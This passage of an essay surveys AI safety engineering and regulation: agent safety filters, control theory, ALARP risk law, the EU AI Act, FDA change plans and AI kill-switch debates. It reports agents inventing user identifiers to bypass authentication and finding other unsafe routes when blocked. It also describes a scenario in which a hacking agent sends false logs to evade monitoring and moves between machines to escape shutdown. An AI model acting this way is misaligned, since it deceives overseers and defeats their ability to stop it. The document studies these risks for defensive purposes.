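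For comparison, Pandya and colleagues trained a filter that could only detect danger and stop. It had the fewest failures, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the car crashed. It didn't help more cars reach the goal. Adding a separate recovery policy helped little, because the filter flagged danger only when the next action would cause a crash, often too late to steer away.

ReGuard comes with no guarantee. In the driving test, it detected only 56 per cent of the actions that led to failure, because it overestimated its ability to recover. It also needs a simulator that reports harm reliably and a fixed definition of harm.

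Engineers could combine the two approaches by replacing HALT with a recovery manoeuvre and estimating its failure rate from logs, as they would for any other action. The ceiling could then never be zero, because the manoeuvre itself would carry some risk.

### The case for more control theory

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that research on AI alignment, or making AI systems do what people want, should be built around formal control theory. Perrier objects that much of this research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise, and that researchers have no common way to describe how one safeguard affects another.

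Perrier proposes organising the safeguards into an Alignment Control Stack with ten layers. The lowest four are hardware, system software, the software framework for building models, and the model's architecture. The next three are the training process, the model's behaviour, and the study of its internal workings. The top three are preferences and safety, interactions between agents, and society. Each layer has its own state, measurements and controls, and changes in one affect the others. For example, new training data can change the behaviour that a filter has to handle.

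A toy model illustrates how two layers might work together:

new w = w − u + noise, y = c·w + noise

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is a training update, and y is a score for the model's behaviour, such as its toxicity. A Kalman filter, a standard method for inferring hidden quantities, estimates the weights from the scores, and a controller uses the estimate to choose updates. Perrier describes the filter and controller as jointly optimal.

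However, the toy model fails Kalman's observability test. Suppose y is the sum of two weights. A score of 4 could come from weights of 3 and 1 or of 1 and 3, and later scores also depend only on the sum. With noise in both weights, uncertainty about their difference keeps growing, so the steady estimator in Perrier's solution doesn't exist. Developers can read the real weights from a file, which removes that problem. But the toy model also assumes a known and very simple formula linking weights to behaviour, and developers have no such formula for a model with billions of weights.

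Perrier anticipates the objection that AI systems are too complex for such methods. He replies that control theory has tools for uncertain systems and that even approximate models can provide useful bounds. *When control meets large language models* (2026) makes a similar case. Baheri and Wei's filter supports Perrier's reply, because they obtained a bound by modelling the software around the language model and leaving the language model itself unknown. In guaranteed safe AI terms, they learned most of the world model from logs.

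*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, also suggests that the model should not issue actions directly. It found "rising intelligence alongside falling guarantees" across the field, with the weakest guarantees where the model did issue actions directly. The best compromise was to let the model adjust the settings of a controller that engineers had already certified.

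### Writing down the state

A language model's exact internal state grows with every word it generates, so *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) uses a compressed stand-in of fixed size. Baheri and Wei compress the state much further, to a set of yes-or-no facts, but each added fact doubles the number of possible states. Twenty facts and thirty actions give 31 million combinations of state and action. Most would never arise, but the filter needs hundreds or thousands of logged uses of each risky combination before it can permit it.

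Some facts also take judgement, such as whether an email contains private information, which a computer can't look up the way it can look up whether a folder is protected. Ray had 23 language models judge whether instructions were harmful, and found that keeping missed violations below 5 per cent meant blocking everything. This was partly because each calibration had only about 17 violations, too few to support a 5 per cent limit for any judge. With a limit of 10 per cent, one of the better judges blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions.

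An engineer may also leave out a fact that matters. Baheri and Wei use a statistical test for whether earlier states still affect what happens next. When they deleted the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven combinations it could check. But passing the test doesn't show that the engineer included every fact that matters. If an action's outcome probabilities can differ between histories by a total of η, the ceiling rises by up to Tη/2 over T steps. On the grid, where history has no effect by design, chance alone produced a measured difference of 0.14. Over 16 steps, a real difference of that size could raise the ceiling by more than 100 percentage points. The test therefore can't show that η is small enough, so engineers have to rely on their knowledge of the software.

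### New situations that look familiar

The filter handles plainly new actions well. If the logs don't show what an action does in some state, and the action could lead to harm, the filter blocks it.

New situations that look like old ones are more dangerous. Suppose that every "write" in the logs changes a setting, and that a later model writes a script to delete the folder at midnight. Because both actions count as writes, the filter assesses the script using the clean record of the settings changes. Strictly, this breaks the assumption that the software responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it, because the list of actions should have distinguished scripts from settings. But the engineer has to know in advance which distinctions matter. The deletion may also happen after the task ends, when the ceiling no longer applies.

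Capable agents do find such gaps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods, describes agents that made up user identifiers to get past an authentication check, and found other unsafe routes when a filter blocked the direct one. Baheri and Wei's ceiling is also valid only while the environment, the interface and the agent's permissions stay the same, so a company that updates its systems every week may struggle to collect enough logs between updates.

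### Harms that nobody listed

The ceiling covers only the harms that somebody has defined. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books an appointment at a clinic for a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why. Every tool works properly and nobody attacks the system, but the agent has revealed private health information.

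Doshi and colleagues adapt a method from aviation safety to find such harms in advance. Developers list everyone the agent affects, what each of them values, how they could lose it and what behaviour would cause the loss. They turn the results into rules that software outside the agent can enforce. In the calendar example, one rule forbids emails that contain information private to somebody other than the recipient, and another requires an email to every attendee after a change. Doshi and colleagues built a small formal model of such a system and searched every possible sequence of events up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them.

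This makes developers less likely to overlook a harm, but the search is limited to harms they have defined. Perrier points out that incomplete goals are a problem for every method based on optimisation, and that robust control can account for attempts to exploit them. But robust methods are designed for the worst case within a set of possibilities that somebody has specified, so they don't help with harms outside that set.

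Doshi and colleagues restrict their proposal to agents with a single task, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for general-purpose agents. A company could still certify that its general-purpose assistant has at most a 5 per cent chance of deleting protected files, but that figure would not cover anything the assistant might do by email.

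## Laws that accept some risk and require a way to stop

A company that can certify a 5 per cent chance of harm still has to know whether 5 per cent is low enough. British safety law has dealt with that question for decades, in factories, mines and nuclear power stations. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and anyone else their business may affect "so far as is reasonably practicable", according to guidance from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator. Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

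### As low as reasonably practicable

The test comes from a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose 100 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in a machine that will run for 20 years. The expected number of deaths is 0.2, and a guard that halves the risk prevents 0.1. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard is worth £200,000. If a cost is "grossly disproportionate" when it exceeds three times the benefit, the employer must fit the guard unless it costs more than £600,000. These figures are invented, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has never set the multiple. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably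 practicable.

HSE also uses numerical limits. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces them to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations that divided risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable if ALARP, and broadly acceptable. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, also from HSE, puts the top of the tolerable region at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A risk below about 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable for both.

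These limits are risk budgets, but employers must keep reducing risk even when they are within them. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the average British worker's risk of a fatal accident is below 1 in 100,000 per year, a hundred times lower than the limit, so for most employers the duty to keep reducing risk matters much more than the limit itself. The duty also grows as safeguards take less money and effort. A software company could once have argued that formal verification took far too much work, but that argument gets weaker as AI reduces the work that proofs require.

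The limits don't transfer easily to new technology. HSE has pointed out that hazards differ between industries and that people accept some more readily than others. The title of Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues' *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* suggests that even experienced engineers make mistakes with the numbers.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also accepts that some risk will remain, but gives no figure for how much is acceptable. Its main safety duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices.

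Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. It must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then control those it can't eliminate, and give users the information they need. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable".

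The EU AI Act doesn't specify who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For most of the stand-alone high-risk uses it lists, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. A regulator can challenge the result later, but two companies could set risk limits that differ by a factor of a hundred and both believe they had complied. Technical standards may narrow that range.

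Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. ISO/IEC's specification on controllability also uses the idea of a safe state. The stop function only has to be proportionate to the circumstances, which allows for systems that can't safely stop at once.

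When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The second check adds little if both people look at the same blurred photograph.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a hiring system learns each month from the people its users hired. If it shortlists too few applicants from one group, few of them get jobs, and the next version ranks the group lower still. A gap that widened by a tenth each month would triple in a year. This rule covers only bias, which had nothing to do with the upward drift of the gain in the small control example. The article's separate requirement that systems be robust against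 errors and faults fits that case better.

Under Article 43, a provider must have a system assessed again after substantially modifying it, including by retraining. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The provider can therefore have a range of future versions assessed at once, much as the Space Launch System's engineers checked stability for every gain within fixed limits.

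Most of this is not yet in force. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 9, 14 and 15. Article 43 is in section 5, so its date seems unchanged, but it will have little effect until the requirements used to assess systems apply.

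### Approving changes before they happen

American regulators can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Normally a manufacturer must apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that is retrained every few months, this would mean frequent applications. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

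Under the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. The second sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, including the scores a version must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination. OpenAI's separate tests of its GPT-4o changes left out the combined assessment. The company can then release any version that follows the plan, but not one that fails its tests. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

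An early example is Caption Guidance, software that coaches people using an ultrasound probe to capture usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future changes. In a trial, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience each scanned 30 patients. Cardiologists judged 98.8 per cent of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. A later version might do better on average but worse on some groups, such as very heavy patients, so a good plan needs pass marks for separate groups as well as an overall one.

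A test that new versions must pass also needs a limit on retries. If a version must detect at least 90 per cent of 200 known cases of a disease and its true detection rate is 88 per cent, it has about a 23 per cent chance of passing by luck. If a company trains ten such versions and tests each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 92 per cent. If it reuses the same cases instead, developers can gradually fit the software to them.

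These plans suit devices with a narrow purpose and an agreed measure of success. For example, a cardiologist can tell whether a picture of the heart is usable. Nobody has a comparable test for a general-purpose agent, and its maker could hardly list in advance every way the next version will behave differently.

### The autumn of the kill switch

For general-purpose AI, the political argument in 2026 was mostly about stopping. In the United States, a bipartisan group in Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. As DW explains, this would involve a series of technical steps and no physical switch. In September Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested making kill switches mandatory. The bill was still in committee in the middle of that month, according to Hall, in *What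 even is an AI kill switch?*

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, with help from the campaign group ControlAI and support from MPs of several parties. The clause, which Sobel sets out in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would let ministers take power to shut down a data centre or the AI systems running in it. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure, and that the failure carried a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption to essential services.

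The clause would require data centres to prepare for an order by installing the equipment needed to obey it, keeping a secure line to the government and holding regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and in some cases the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation.

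In September Lord Clement-Jones brought a similar proposal to the House of Lords (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government rejected it, and the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought that a British switch would do little to protect anyone from superintelligent systems built in America.

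This is a good reply to anyone who expects a national switch to end the danger from AI, but it is weaker against Sobel, whose clause is about a system doing damage from a data centre within the government's reach. The power to shut down that system would be useful even if it didn't extend abroad. It would be useless against an attack from servers in another country, and the government did not estimate which case is more likely.

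On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails that he wants in an international "Manchester Compact". The first is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and out of the wrong hands. The announcement also includes a promise to pass the cybersecurity bill, which brings data centres under its rules, but doesn't mention a power to shut them down.

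No engineer could keep a promise of "always", and the compact will need limits closer to HSE's if anyone is to check whether a country has complied. The AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law to slow or regulate frontier AI, and also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. He worried that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds may be right about how the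 companies would respond, but a government that avoids making rules in case its suppliers leave has already lost some control over them.

### What a switch could do

Experts mostly agree that stopping one system on known servers is easy. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall. He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gives the example of AI used to spread a computer worm. Defenders would have to stop every copy at the same time, device by device, according to RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026).

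Papernot also warns that cutting off computing power will do more harm as businesses and hospitals come to depend on it. Turning off a data centre could then hurt people.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggests building a keep-alive signal into every data-centre chip. If the chip doesn't receive a message from the authorities each minute, it stops. A system therefore can't keep running by cutting off the people who would stop it. But if one message in a million went missing, a chip would stop about every ten minutes at a site with 100,000 chips. Engineers could let chips miss a few messages before stopping, though this would give a rogue system a few more minutes. They would still have to protect the transmitter, whose failure would stop every chip at once, and the signal, which an attacker might forge.

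Someone then has to decide whether to use the switch. Vermeer points out that companies have little incentive to do so, since a shutdown costs them money and lets competitors get ahead. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School thinks a switch is hopeless unless a company has settled its policies in advance. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI set itself the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such procedures would remove the delay of waiting for a manager, but they would also make the monitor's errors more damaging and let anyone who could fool the monitor shut down the company's agents.

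### Pulling the plug

Cutting the electricity sounds like the surest method. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University, examined whether American authorities could do it and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and legally. The paper puts it at the end of a ladder of responses:

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
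|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and revoke its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been compromised |
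| Force network companies to cut it off | Many private firms | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are doubtful |
| Cut the power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system runs abroad |

Colgan and colleagues focus on a moderately dangerous system because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a clear national emergency. In their scenario, a medium-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for hacking and runs it in rented space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and begins extorting money. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring does not detect the attacks. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

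If the firms involved won't act, the realistic route is a court order, which takes time. Officials first have to find the machines, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so they have many more places to search. Cutting the grid connection may then fail to stop the machines, since on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid in two recent events.

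The six steps can fail together, like the heater and its cut-out. Colgan and colleagues note that a capable system could cause several of them to fail by deceiving the people in charge or taking over the computers that would carry out their order. And if the agent can move to new machines faster than officials can find it, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

The paper criticises current proposals for focusing on who should give the order to stop and neglecting how anyone would carry it out. Sobel's clause does better than most on this point. An afternoon drill that included the backup generators would expose at least one of the problems.

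### Thresholds that developers set themselves

Until governments set limits, the thresholds that developers set for themselves are the nearest thing to a risk budget for the most capable models. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one such set of thresholds. In its April 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development. By December 2026, OpenAI had given this rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The AI Security Institute found that both had broken its hardest hacking test and reported that the result supported the rating. According to Constantin,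 they did so in five hours.

So the threshold is measurable enough to trigger action, even though "many" and "well-defended" leave some room for argument. The test is less informative about risk, because the institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the simulated network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a serious attack, the safeguards stop 999 of them, and the model succeeds half the time for anyone who gets through. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.5 a year. If the safeguards stop only 990, it is 5. The hacking test helps estimate the model's success rate, but the number of people who try and the share the safeguards stop matter just as much.

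The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without giving a probability. HSE proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 500,000 per year for an accident that killed 5,000.

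Nobody could confirm a rate that low by experience, because it would take about 1.5 million accident-free years. Nuclear engineers face the same difficulty, so they estimate the rate by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, many of which they can measure. AI developers can measure how often their safeguards stop known attacks, but attackers look for new ones, so past rates may be a poor guide to future ones.

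OpenAI's thresholds therefore can't yet serve as a risk budget. The other half of the British rule would be easier to apply. For each safeguard the company has left out, an inspector could ask whether its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The answer would often be useful even if estimates of the total risk differed by a factor of ten.
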